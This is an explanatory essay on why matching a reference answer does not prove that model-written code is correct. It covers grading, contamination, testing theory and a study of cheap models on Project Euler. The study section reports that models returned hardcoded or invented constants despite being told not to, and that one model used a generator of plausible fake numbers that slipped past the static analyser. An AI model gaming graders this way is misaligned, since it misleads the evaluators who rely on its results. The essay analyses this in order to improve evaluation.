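# Does knowing a problem's correct answer show that an algorithm is correct? What this means for grading code by its output

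## What is the difference between having the right answer and having a correct algorithm?

An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input into an output in definite steps, and a program is an algorithm written in code that a computer can run. People usually test a program by running it and comparing its output with the correct output. Researchers grade programs written by large language models the same way, often thousands at a time and usually without anyone reading the code. This output-only grading scores code by what it prints or returns, regardless of how it produced that result.

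Grading code by its output takes little work and leaves little to opinion, but a right output can have several causes. A model can produce the right answer by working it out, reproducing it from training data, finding it on a web page or guessing. Only working it out bears directly on whether the program is correct.

### Problems, answers and correct programs

In computer science, a problem is broader than a question with one answer. Washington State University's *Algorithms*, a page of course notes, defines a problem as a specification of the desired relationship between inputs and outputs, and a correct algorithm as one that halts with the right output for every instance of the problem. Lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) describe the specification as a mathematical function from valid inputs to expected outputs. If f is that function, a final answer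 is its value at one input, such as f(1000), while a correct program returns f(n) for every valid n within the problem's time and memory limits.

A course reading from the University of Washington divides correctness into three properties: no valid input may cause an error, the algorithm must always stop, and any value it returns must be right. An algorithm that sometimes returns nothing is therefore incorrect, even if every value it does return is right. In the reading's example, an algorithm that sums a list of integers must handle lists of any length and in any order, but it may fail on fractions because the problem covers only integers.

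Project Euler is a website with about a thousand mathematical puzzles to solve by computer. The first is to find the sum of all multiples of 3 or 5 below 1000, which is 233168. The puzzle includes a smaller example, in which the multiples below 10 are 3, 5, 6 and 9, and their sum is 23. Rosetta Code's *Sum multiples of 3 and 5*, a page that collects solutions in many programming languages, gives the general problem of finding f(n), the sum of all positive multiples of 3 or 5 below n.

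A formula gives the sum of the positive multiples of 3 or 5 below n. There are m = floor((n − 1)/k) positive multiples of k below n, where "floor" means rounding down, and they add up to k × m(m + 1)/2. The formula adds the sums for k = 3 and k = 5, then subtracts the sum for k = 15, because the first two sums both include the multiples of 15. For n = 1000, the three counts are 333, 199 and 66, and the result is 166833 + 99500 − 33165 = 233168.

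Suppose we grade three programs. Program A applies the formula. Program B has one instruction, which prints 233168. Program C is a copy of A, except that it counts the multiples of 3 with floor(n/3) instead of floor((n − 1)/3). The formula subtracts 1 because the sum includes only multiples below n, not n itself. *Problem 1*, Brumme's published solution to the puzzle, reduces the limit by one at the start for the same reason. When 3 does not divide n, both expressions give the same count and C is right. When 3 divides n, C includes n among the multiples, and its result is too large by n.

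| Program | What it does | n = 9 | n = 10 | n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | applies the formula | 14 | 23 | 233168 |
| B | prints a constant | 233168 | 233168 | 233168 |
| C | applies the formula with one wrong count | 23 | 23 | 233168 |

All three pass a grader that tests only n = 1000. Adding the small case from the puzzle's text, n = 10, would expose B but not C, because 3 divides neither 10 nor 1000.

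Taken literally, the Project Euler puzzle has only one instance, so by the textbook definition program B solves it by printing 233168. B is incorrect when the problem is to compute f(n) for all n. Much of the trouble with grading by final answer arises because the grader checks one input, while people who read the score have the general problem in mind.

### Three ways to grade a program

The simplest grader compares one final answer with a reference answer, which it treats as correct. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) chose Project Euler puzzles for this kind of grading because each has a single unambiguous number as its answer, so they could judge correctness without a set of tests. They gave three inexpensive models 992 of the puzzles and told them not to put known answers directly into the code.

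A test suite checks a program on a set of inputs, using expected outputs or other checks, and the program has to pass all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a typical example, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with two groups of tests. One group fails on the original code and should pass after the repair. The other passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards, to show that the repair broke nothing else. The model cannot see the tests, so their inputs are held-out inputs. Using a test suite is still output-only grading, but on more inputs. A suite with n = 9, 10 and 1000 would catch both B and C, but no finite suite covers every n.

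A reviewer can also check a program by reading its code. Seeing what program B does takes about a second. Program C takes longer because most of it is right, and the reviewer has to check whether n belongs in the count. The strictest form of this check is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification on all valid inputs. Software can also do some of the reading. Adikari and Herath sorted the models' code with a static analyser, which examines source code without running it. Its classes included genuine computation, a bare constant, and real computation whose result a constant then overrides.

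Any of these graders can pass a wrong program (false acceptance), as happens with B and C at n = 1000, or fail a correct one (false rejection).

### How a right output comes about

Program A gets 233168 by computation, which is the route that a grader hopes for.

A model can also recall an answer or a piece of code from its training data instead of working it out. This can happen when the training data contains a benchmark's problems, answers or solutions, which is called contamination. OpenAI compares it to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise them, but they will do better than students who never had them. In one probe, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a task number and part of a bug description from the web framework Django, and the model reproduced the original human repair, including the class and method names and the new condition. Adikari and Herath point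 out that people have discussed the early Project Euler puzzles online much more than the later ones, and 233168 appears on Rosetta Code next to working programs. A model that recalls only the number can write program B, while one that recalls a good solution can write program A, which is correct even though the model worked nothing out.

A model with web access can look up the answer during the test, even if its training data is clean. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this in agents that search the web while answering medical questions. They distinguish three levels of leakage: the search returns addresses that point to the benchmark, a page contains the question or its source passage, or a page contains both the question and its answer. In their example, an agent finds the answer on a study-help site, abandons the reasoning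 it had begun, and adopts that answer.

A right answer can also come from search or guessing. Blind guessing works well for yes-or-no questions and badly for six-digit numbers. Adikari and Herath found a routine that generated a plausible number from each puzzle's index and ignored its text; it answered 792 puzzles and got none right. Informed guessing can do much better. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a competitive-programming benchmark, discusses a colouring game on a row of up to 500,000 cells. The solver computes a table of values for short rows by brute force and notices that from length 100 onwards the values repeat every 34 steps. A short program then handles long rows by reducing them to short ones. The program is correct because the repetition holds in this game, but the table alone does not prove that it holds. If the pattern had broken down later, the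 same approach would have produced a program that was right on every small test and wrong on some longer rows.

Errors can also cancel, or fail to show on the input the grader uses. Software engineers call this coincidental correctness. According to *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018), a fault causes a visible failure only if the run reaches the faulty line, the line then puts a wrong value into the program's memory, and that value reaches the output. In weak coincidental correctness, the run reaches the fault but no wrong value arises. Program C at n = 1000 is an example, since floor(1000/3) and floor(999/3) are both 333.

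In the strong form, the program computes a wrong value and a later step hides it. Suppose C reported only whether the sum is odd or even. At n = 12 it would compute 45 instead of 33 and still correctly report "odd". Steps that discard information like this are common in ordinary code. In a study of 395 real Java defects, Abou Assi and colleagues counted far more tests in which a wrong value was hidden than tests that failed.

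Language models produce programs like C without any intent to deceive a grader. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "counterfeit" for incorrect programs that a model readily generates and that pass some weak check. Most of the counterfeits it examined had a mistake in the algorithm or its coding, ignored or misread a detail of the specification, or missed a corner case. C has a coding mistake that shows up only on a third of all integers, which is a large share for a corner case.

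These routes can combine, because many current models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through the problem before giving an answer or a program. A model might add up the multiples correctly in its trace, reach 233168, and then write program B. The number in the program is then an inherited answer, one that comes from the trace and that the program does not compute. Putting an expected output into code as a constant is hardcoding, whether the constant comes from a trace, from memory or from a website, and the text of program B is the same in each case. Sometimes the trace shows where the answer came from. OpenAI reports a task whose tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 remarked in its trace that this parameter was perhaps added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, which it knew from the project's later history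 rather than deduced from the task.

Checking whether a program's output agrees with the model's stated answer is nearly useless if the program simply repeats that answer, because the two will always match. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes this agreement from correctness, since the two values can match when both are wrong.

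### When a correct method gives a wrong output

A wrong output does not show that the method was wrong, either. A loop that checks every number below n and adds the multiples of 3 or 5 is a correct algorithm. Rosetta Code offers extra credit for an efficient solution at n = 10²⁰, where the loop would take about three thousand years at a billion numbers a second. Program A is fast enough at that size, but in a language with 64-bit integers it would fail even at n = 10¹⁰, because the sum is too large for a 64-bit integer.

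*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) gave models an expert's written explanation of the solution to each of 83 contest problems, so the models only had to turn a correct method into a working program. Even GPT-5, a 2025 model and the strongest of the 19 tested, failed about a sixth of the problems. A contest judge reports that a program gave a wrong answer, crashed, or used too much time or memory, but this doesn't show whether the method or the code was at fault, so someone has to read the submission. Zheng and colleagues had contest medallists go through 125 failed submissions from the model o3-mini line by line, and they found more errors in the ideas than in the coding.

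A grader sometimes rejects a solution even though its method and code are both correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a grader may mark a correct solution wrong because the model wrote the answer in an unexpected format. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a valid fix that uses another name fails before the tests can check what it does.

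### What depends on the grade

Output-only grading is used to train models as well as to benchmark them. In reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded outputs more likely, the reward for mathematics and code now often comes from an automatic check. Verma's practitioner's book *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives unit tests and exact-match comparisons as examples. If the check tests only f(1000), programs A, B and C receive the same reward, so training does not favour A. A check can also reject correct work, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes incorrect solutions that pass as the only failure left in this approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that such rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality, even where an objective check exists.

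*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* rewards programs for passing tests on their separate parts as well as for the final answer. But its weights place any correct answer in valid format above any incorrect one, so poor code that reaches the right answer by luck scores higher than code that is sound except for one late error.

Companies also act on the scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that the company uses such results in its deployment and safety decisions. In February 2026, OpenAI advised other developers to replace SWE-bench Verified with a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the advice in July, after an audit from which it estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken. Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict and failed correct programs, while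 others had tests that checked too little and passed incomplete repairs.

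## How much does a matching output say about a program?

When a program's output matches the reference answer, the question is how likely the program is to be correct. Bayes' rule answers it from three numbers. The prior, p, is the share of programs that are correct before anyone runs them. The other two are a, the share of correct programs whose output matches, and w, the share of wrong programs whose output matches anyway, which is the grader's rate of false acceptance. The probability that a program is correct, given a match, is then

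p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × w).

A correct program nearly always matches, unless it runs out of time or the grader rejects its format. So a is close to 1, and the formula shortens to p / (p + (1 − p) × w). For a given prior, the result then depends only on w.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 programs are correct, so the prior is 0.4. If wrong programs match 44.3% of the time, 266 of the 600 wrong ones match, and a program that matches is correct with probability 400/666, or 0.60. If wrong programs match only 0.1% of the time, fewer than one of the 600 is expected to match, and the probability rises to 0.9985. Both rates come from Adikari and Herath, who measured how often constants that models had put in their code agreed with the published answers to early and late Project Euler puzzles. The rates describe one kind of wrong program, so they are only illustrative here.

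| Prior | w = 50% | w = 44.3% | w = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.991 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.9985 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |

The prior hardly matters when w is small, but when w is large the result is only slightly higher than the prior. A strong model's programs are probably correct after passing a weak test, mostly because they were probably correct before it.

The pass rate alone does not determine w. In the example with 44.3%, about 67% of all programs match. The pass rate would be the same if 666 of the programs were correct and no wrong program matched. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the grader, such as results on more inputs or a review of the code.

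### What makes wrong programs match

A wrong program can match the correct answer by coincidence, by recall, or because its error does not change the output on the tested input. Recall here includes answers that a model looked up or took from its reasoning trace, since the program does not compute those either. If each wrong program that matches is counted under only one of these three causes, w is the sum of their shares.

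The chance of a coincidental match depends mainly on how many answers are plausible. There are nine billion ten-digit numbers, so a blind guess at one almost never succeeds. A blind guess at a yes-or-no answer succeeds half the time. If a program had a 0.4 probability of being correct beforehand, a match on such an answer raises it only to 0.57. Numerical answers can also be easy to guess if they come from a narrow range. *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for random answers on two small tasks. Random answers get 50% on whether a string of brackets is balanced and 44% on the length of the longest series of items that two sequences share in the same order. The sequences had at most six items, so the answer could only be a small number. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, scored 38% on the second task, below the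 random baseline.

Recall depends on whether the answer was in the training data or accessible during the test, not on how many answers are possible. A model that has seen a ten-digit answer often enough can write it down as easily as "yes".

Whether an error shows in the output depends on the input and on how much of the result the program prints. Program C, the formula with one wrong count, is right for two thirds of all n. If it printed only "odd" or "even", it would be right for five sixths, because its error changes the parity only when n is an odd multiple of 3. A yes-or-no output is easier to guess and also hides more mistakes.

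### Why long computations are hard to fake

Output grading works best on long computations where each step uses the previous step's result. An early mistake usually carries through to the end, and the program is then unlikely to reach the correct answer by chance.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues relied on this argument. They described 30 textbook algorithms in plain English and had three OpenAI models carry them out step by step in text, each on ten random inputs. They graded only the value in the last line of each trace. On the 26 algorithms without heavy arithmetic, GPT-4 got all 260 cases right, while the two older models averaged about 35%. Some traces ran to a hundred lines, too many for people to check. They argue that people don't need to check every line, because a model is less likely to pass every case for the wrong reason when the algorithm is more complex.

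For five of the algorithms, the researchers compared the intermediate results with those of a real program. GPT-4 made no mistakes. Of the two older models' 100 runs, 65 contained at least one wrong intermediate result, and at least two of those 65 (3%) still ended with the right answer. That rate is for single runs on small inputs. Getting all ten inputs right by luck would be far rarer.

Four other algorithms needed heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying decimals and computing sines. GPT-4 followed the instructions for these too, but it guessed numbers it could not compute and carried on as if they were right. None of the three models' 120 runs on these algorithms gave a correct answer, even with an allowed error of 0.1.

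This argument applies only to computed answers. Recalling an answer skips the computation, so requiring more steps doesn't expose it. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues could largely set recall aside because they drew their inputs at random from a vast range, and those inputs were unlikely to be online with their answers. A Project Euler puzzle, however, has had the same input for everyone since it was published. If computing its answer takes a billion steps, guessing is hopeless, but a model that has read the answer can recall it without doing any of those steps.

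Nor does the argument cover a mistake that produces no wrong value on the tested input, like program C's at n = 1000.

### What more tests add

A wrong program that fails on a share q of all inputs passes k tests drawn independently at random with probability (1 − q)^k. Program C has q = 1/3, so it passes one random test with probability 2/3 and ten with probability (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. If every wrong program were like C and the prior probability of correctness were 0.4, passing one test would raise that probability to 0.5, and passing ten would raise it to 0.975.

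The inputs have to be random, or at least varied in the right way. A tester who tries only n = 10, 100, 1000 and so on will never catch the error in program C, because no power of ten is divisible by 3.

Real wrong programs also differ in how often they fail, and testing first removes those that fail most often. Suppose 540 of the 600 wrong programs are like C and the other 60 fail on one input in a million. After ten random tests, about nine of the 540 remain, and almost all of the 60. A program that has passed all ten is correct with probability 0.85. Ninety more tests raise this only to 0.87, because nearly all the wrong programs left are the ones that fail on one input in a million.

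A tester without a prior can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a program passes n random tests, the 95% limit is the value of q at which (1 − q)^n equals 0.05. For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The limit is about 1% after 300 tests without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. For ten tests the rule gives 30%, but the exact limit is 26%, which is just low enough to exclude program C.

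A limit of 1% means that a program failing more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean the program is 95% likely to be correct, and no number of tests reduces the limit to zero. Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, uses the same kind of calculation, in which 45 tests without a failure give 90% confidence that the program succeeds at least 95% of the time. He found the pair of percentages awkward because nobody knows whether high confidence in a modest success rate is better than modest confidence in a high one. He also thought the number of tests was much too low, and was troubled that it is the same for a ten-line program and an operating system.

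His more serious objection is that the limit holds only for inputs drawn the way the tester drew them. Hamlet gives the example of a program that processes radar signals. Real signals are highly structured, while inputs drawn uniformly from everything the program could accept are almost all noise, so the program could pass thousands of these tests and still fail on the first signal from an aircraft. Even tests drawn from real use can leave parts of the code barely tested. Earlier steps process the input before it reaches a routine deep inside the program, so many different inputs may give that routine the same value, and running them all tests it on only that value. Hamlet compares this to drawing balls from an urn with a magnet and concluding that they are all silver in colour, when the magnet can't pick up the brass ones.

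Hamlet proposed running enough random tests to guarantee correctness with a chosen probability, without relying on the input distribution. But his calculation assumes that each test has at least some minimum chance of exposing a failure. If a program fails on one input in a billion, each test has almost no chance of exposing the failure, so the guarantee does not cover the rare failures that matter most here.

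### Why no finite test suite is enough in general

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the classic statement of the problem. Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A computer that does a billion multiplications a second would need about seven months, but for two 64-bit numbers it would need around 10²² years. Faster hardware has raised the number of inputs that can be tested, but it still can't test every input to some programs.

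The multiplier would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but it has to get all of them right because nobody knows in advance which ones it will be given. A tester who looks only at its inputs and outputs may leave whole classes of critical cases untested. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...", and that a convincing case for correctness has to use the program's internal structure.

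He also pointed out that a program is less likely to be correct the more components it has. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. If each function is correct with a probability of 0.9985, the better case in the illustration above, a program made of a thousand such functions, with independent errors, is entirely correct with a probability of only 0.22.

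An incorrect program can pass any finite test suite that leaves out at least one valid input. It can store the right outputs for the inputs in the suite and return something wrong for all others. When a problem has infinitely many inputs, every finite suite leaves some out, so passing one cannot show that a program is correct. Hamlet similarly argues that a hostile programmer who knew a method that looks for common mistakes could adjust a wrong program until it passed.

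Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can show the absence of errors. Their theorem relies on two properties of a criterion, the rule that determines which test suites count as thorough. As Zhu, Hall and May (1997) explain in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a criterion is reliable if a program that passes one suite satisfying it passes every such suite. It is valid if, for every error in a program, at least one suite satisfying it can reveal the error. If a criterion has both properties, passing one suite that satisfies it proves the program correct, because the program would then pass every such suite, and any error would have made it fail at least one.

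Such a criterion is hard to find. Running every line of a program, or every path through it, is usually not enough, as Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example. Program C, a formula with no branches, is another example. A single run at n = 1000 covers every line and the only path, and the output is right.

Zhu, Hall and May credit Howden with the 1976 result that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid for all programs. Such a criterion would let us decide whether any program was correct by generating one test suite and running it, and no algorithm can decide that for programs in general. Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem therefore doesn't contradict Dijkstra, because it replaces proving that the program is correct with proving that the criterion is reliable and valid.

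### When a finite set of tests is a proof

Finite testing can prove a program correct when we know enough about it to rule out most of the ways it could be wrong. The simplest case is a function with a small set of possible inputs. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, notes that a tester can prove such a function correct by trying every input.

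Martin (1976), in *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, proved that a finite set of tests is also enough to determine whether two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the set's size, which is about 20 for a million programs if the logarithm is base 2. Such tests also exist for all programs below a given length, since there are finitely many of them. But there is no general method for finding those tests, because it would have to decide which of the programs differ.

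Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, instead restricted the structure, considering only software control structure that a finite-state machine can model. Such a machine moves between a fixed number of states, like a turnstile that is locked or open. If the paper's assumptions about the machine hold, Chow's tests are guaranteed to reveal its errors.

Polynomials are the clearest example. A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. If two polynomials of degree at most d agree at d + 1 points, their difference has d + 1 roots, so it is zero and the two are the same.

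For the sum of multiples of 3 or 5, we can write n as 15m + s, with s between 0 and 14. For each fixed s, the counts in the formula grow linearly with m, so the sum is a polynomial in m of degree 2. Suppose we have read a program and know that it also computes a polynomial of degree at most 2 for each s. Three tests for each of the 15 values of s are then enough to show that it is right for every n, leaving aside numbers too large for the machine. The inputs n = 1 to 45 provide these tests. Programs A, B and C all have this form, and only A passes. But a program with an extra line that returns 0 when n is a million would also pass, and we would only learn that it lacks the required form by reading the code.

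Polynomials with several variables can require many more fixed test points. Lipton notes in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2009) that a tester who can only evaluate a polynomial of degree d in v variables may need (d + 1)^v points to be certain that it is not zero everywhere. For degree 10 and 20 variables, this is about 7 × 10²⁰ points.

Testing at random points works much better. If the tester picks each variable's value at random from a set of M numbers, a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most a d/M chance of equaling zero there, by the Schwartz-Zippel lemma. With degree 10 and a million numbers to choose from, one test has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing a difference, and two independent tests have at most a 1 in ten billion chance of both missing it.

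The proof builds on the single-variable case. We can write the polynomial in powers of its first variable, with coefficients that are polynomials in the others. If i is the highest power that appears, its coefficient has degree at most d − i, so random values for the other variables make that coefficient zero with probability at most (d − i)/M. If the coefficient is not zero, what remains is a polynomial of degree i in the first variable, which a random value makes zero with probability at most i/M. The probability that the whole polynomial is zero is therefore at most the sum of these two bounds, d/M.

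Lipton and Richard DeMillo, who came to this result through program testing, published a version with a slightly weaker bound in 1978. Schwartz, in *Probabilistic algorithms for verification of polynomial identities*, emphasised that the probability of a correct verdict is guaranteed in advance, which is not true of ordinary random testing. For polynomials, the tester chooses the distribution, and w is at most d/M for every wrong candidate, however its author arrived at it. Arbitrary programs have no such limit, because a wrong program can differ from the right one on a single input. Many computations can be rewritten as polynomial identities, and *Spot checking polynomial identities* (2026) mentions that this is widely used in zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why.

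Program checkers instead check each output as the program produces it. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (2008) traces the idea to work in the mid-1980s by Blum and Kannan, and by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. A checker takes a program and one input, and may run the program on other inputs it selects. It almost always accepts if the program is correct on every input, and almost always rejects if the program's output on the given input is wrong. It does not need a reference answer, and researchers aim for checkers that run faster than the best known program for the problem.

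Even a yes-or-no answer can become convincing in this way. Two networks are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Suppose a program answers that two networks, G and H, are not isomorphic. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen network, and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to G. If the program is correct, it answers yes exactly when the coin chose G. If G and H are actually isomorphic, the shuffled network doesn't reveal the coin toss, so the program's answer matches the toss only half the time. The probability that a wrong "no" passes 20 rounds is about one in a million.

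Most problems have no known checker this simple, and writing one takes skill. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) uses formal methods to examine checkers from LEDA, a commercial library for combinatorial and geometric computing, and one case study revealed an error. Even a sound checker checks only the output for the given input, so it would pass program B at n = 1000.

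## Does recalling a published answer go with a correct program?

Answers to Project Euler puzzles have been public for about two decades, so a model may be able to recall an answer before it writes any code, but that doesn't necessarily make its program more likely to be correct. Adikari and Herath examined thousands of programs written for these puzzles. Their results show how often models returned a recalled answer instead of computing one, but not whether recalling the answer helps a model write a correct program.

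### What the models wrote

Adikari and Herath took the first 1,000 puzzles and withheld eight to see how the models would respond to a missing file, leaving 992. They tested Google's Gemini Flash 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran all three in Cursor, a coding tool that lets a model read and write files, and also ran Haiku in Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. They tested each of these four combinations with two prompts, for a total of eight conditions. Prompt 1 asked for the solutions to a hundred puzzles in a single Java class, and prompt 2 asked for a separate class for each puzzle.

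Each solution had to be a method, a named block of code, that computes the answer and returns it. Both prompts banned known answers and told the model to keep the first code it wrote without checking it. The models wrote 7,593 methods. Others are missing because the models skipped whole blocks of puzzles. Haiku in Cursor, for example, skipped puzzles 101 to 200 under both prompts.

The static analyser then put every method into one of six classes.

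| What the method does | Methods | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computes an answer and returns it | 4,434 | 58.4% |
| Computes something, but returns a constant instead | 246 | 3.2% |
| Returns a bare constant | 1,280 | 16.9% |
| Returns a made-up value, with a comment admitting it | 317 | 4.2% |
| Returns a sentence where a number belongs | 100 | 1.3% |
| Never sets an answer | 1,216 | 16.0% |

The last four classes contain 2,913 methods, or 38.4%, with no attempt to compute the answer. The paper's conclusion gives 37.8%, but the counts support 38.4%. Adikari and Herath describe these methods as the ones that do not compute the value they return. That description also fits the 246 methods that compute something and then return a constant. Including them raises the share to 41.6%.

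The share of non-attempts ranged from 4.7% to 87.0% across the eight conditions and did not depend only on the model. Prompt 2 led to fewer non-attempts than prompt 1 in all four combinations of model and tool. Haiku skipped the computation more often in Cursor than in Claude Code under prompt 1, but more often in Claude Code under prompt 2. Adikari and Herath ran each condition only once, so some of these differences may be chance, but the same model can still write a program for a puzzle in one setting and a constant in another.

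Most of the methods that the analyser classed as never setting an answer did return one. GPT-5.4 mini returned a value for all 992 puzzles under both prompts, although the analyser put 792 of its methods in this class under prompt 1 and 399 under prompt 2. The 792 evidently used the generator of plausible numbers mentioned earlier, which multiplies the puzzle's number by 97, adds 13 and scrambles the result with a few rounds of arithmetic. A search for constants misses it because the value is computed, and a search for repeated answers misses it because every value is different. The only signs of the generator that Adikari and Herath found were its wrong answers and its speed, which was about a thousand times that of any real attempt.

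The 399 are probably wrappers, methods that only pass the request on to code in another class. The analyser found no answers in the wrappers themselves.

### Where the right answers came from

Adikari and Herath then ran the code, calling each method once with a limit of 60 seconds. Of 7,936 requests, 6,981 returned an answer, and 900 of those answers were right (12.9%). Most of the requests that returned no answer failed because the method did not exist, crashed or ran out of time. The low score reflects the use of inexpensive models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) reports that the strongest models of April 2026 had an even chance of solving recent puzzles that took the fastest human solvers roughly 2.5 to 4.3 hours.

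The paper's tables list the right answers in each condition, the right answers from methods classed as computation, and the constants that match a published answer. Subtraction gives the number of remaining right answers.

| Condition | Right answers | From computation | Matching constants | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Cursor, prompt 1 | 154 | 133 | 21 | 0 |
| Gemini, Cursor, prompt 2 | 241 | 211 | 29 | 1 |
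| GPT, Cursor, prompt 1 | 132 | 116 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT, Cursor, prompt 2 | 132 | 81 | 15 | 36 |
| Haiku, Cursor, prompt 1 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku, Cursor, prompt 2 | 74 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku, Claude Code, prompt 1 | 76 | 65 | 11 | 0 |
| Haiku, Claude Code, prompt 2 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 900 | 771 | 92 | 37 |

The analyser classed the methods behind 771 of the 900 right answers as genuine computation, so up to 129 right answers came from something else. The true number is probably closer to 92, the number of matching constants. Of the other 37, 36 come from GPT-5.4 mini under prompt 2, the condition with the 399 apparent wrappers. That model gave 132 right answers under each prompt, of which 116 were classed as computed under prompt 1 and 81 under prompt 2. Counting the 36 as computed would raise the prompt 2 figure to 117, almost the same as under prompt 1, which suggests that those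 wrappers led to real programs.

In this study, a right answer was evidence that the program had computed it. About 86% of the right answers came from methods classed as computation, compared with 53% of the wrong ones. But a method counts as computation if its own code produced the value, even if that code is wrong for other inputs. Program C from the first section would count, and so would a program that the model had memorised. Each puzzle has only one input, so running the code could not tell these cases apart.

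The constants are more direct evidence of recall. Of the 1,843 constants the models returned, 92 matched the published answer. The match rate was 44.3% for problems 1 to 100 and 0.1% from problem 401 onwards, where there was only one match. The other 91 matches were all at or below problem 345. Adikari and Herath conclude that the models remembered early answers and invented late ones. For a few matches, the model may instead have worked out the answer before it wrote the code. That is plausible for the problem about multiples of 3 or 5, but much less so for problem 10, which asks for the sum of all primes below two million.

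The 44.3% covers only the puzzles for which a model returned a constant, so it does not measure the share of early answers that the models could recall. The models also differed in when they returned a constant. GPT-5.4 mini returned 16 constants under prompt 2, and 15 were right, so it seems to have returned them where it could recall the answer. Haiku returned 725 constants in its four conditions, and only 11 were right, so most of its constants were made up.

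For the same reason, the study can't show whether recall goes with a correct program. Each method either returned a constant or computed an answer, so it gives evidence about the model's memory or its program, but not both. A model sometimes ran on the same puzzle under two prompts, so the data might include cases where it returned the right constant under one prompt and wrote a program under the other. Even then, the program would have run on only one input.

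### Why recall and correct code rise together

Right answers and matching constants were both concentrated among the early puzzles. The paper's figure of correct answers by problem number wrongly shows only zeros for the two conditions in which Haiku used Claude Code, although the results table lists 76 and 55 right answers for them. The figure's other six rows add up to the table's totals. Of the 769 right answers in those rows, 478 are for the first hundred puzzles and 170 for the second hundred.

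Early puzzles are also easier, so this doesn't by itself show that models write better programs when they remember the answer. Project Euler tells newcomers that, as a rule of thumb, the more people have solved a problem, the easier it is, and advises them to use those numbers to decide where to start.

The early puzzles are also the ones people write about. Brumme mentions in *Why do I publish my solutions?* that the site asks solvers not to publish their solutions elsewhere. However, its rules allow public analysis of problems 1 to 100, so the programmer ivanovmp felt free to post videos of solving them. A challenge in freeCodeCamp's *People often ask me "how can I get into competitive programming?"* had participants solve the first 100 and add each solution to a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to *posting project euler solutions in my blog* (2009), a wiki for the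 programming language Haskell already had code for the first 200.

Early puzzles are therefore easier for a model to solve than late ones, and the model has probably seen their answers more often. These differences are enough to make both recalled answers and correct programs more common on early puzzles, even if neither affects the other. Statisticians call this confounding by a common cause.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a model is given 100 early puzzles and 100 late ones. It knows the answers to 50 of the early puzzles and writes correct programs for 90 of them. It knows the answers to 10 of the late puzzles and writes correct programs for 10 of them. Within each group, the model is equally likely to write a correct program whether or not it knows the answer.

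| Puzzles | Answer known, program correct | Answer known, program wrong | Answer unknown, program correct | Answer unknown, program wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 early | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| 100 late | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| All 200 | 46 | 14 | 54 | 86 |

The program is correct for 90% of the early puzzles and 10% of the late ones, whether or not the model knows the answer. Recall appears to double the chance of a correct program only when all 200 puzzles are pooled. The program is then correct in 46 of the 60 cases where the model knows the answer (77%) and in 54 of the 140 where it does not (39%).

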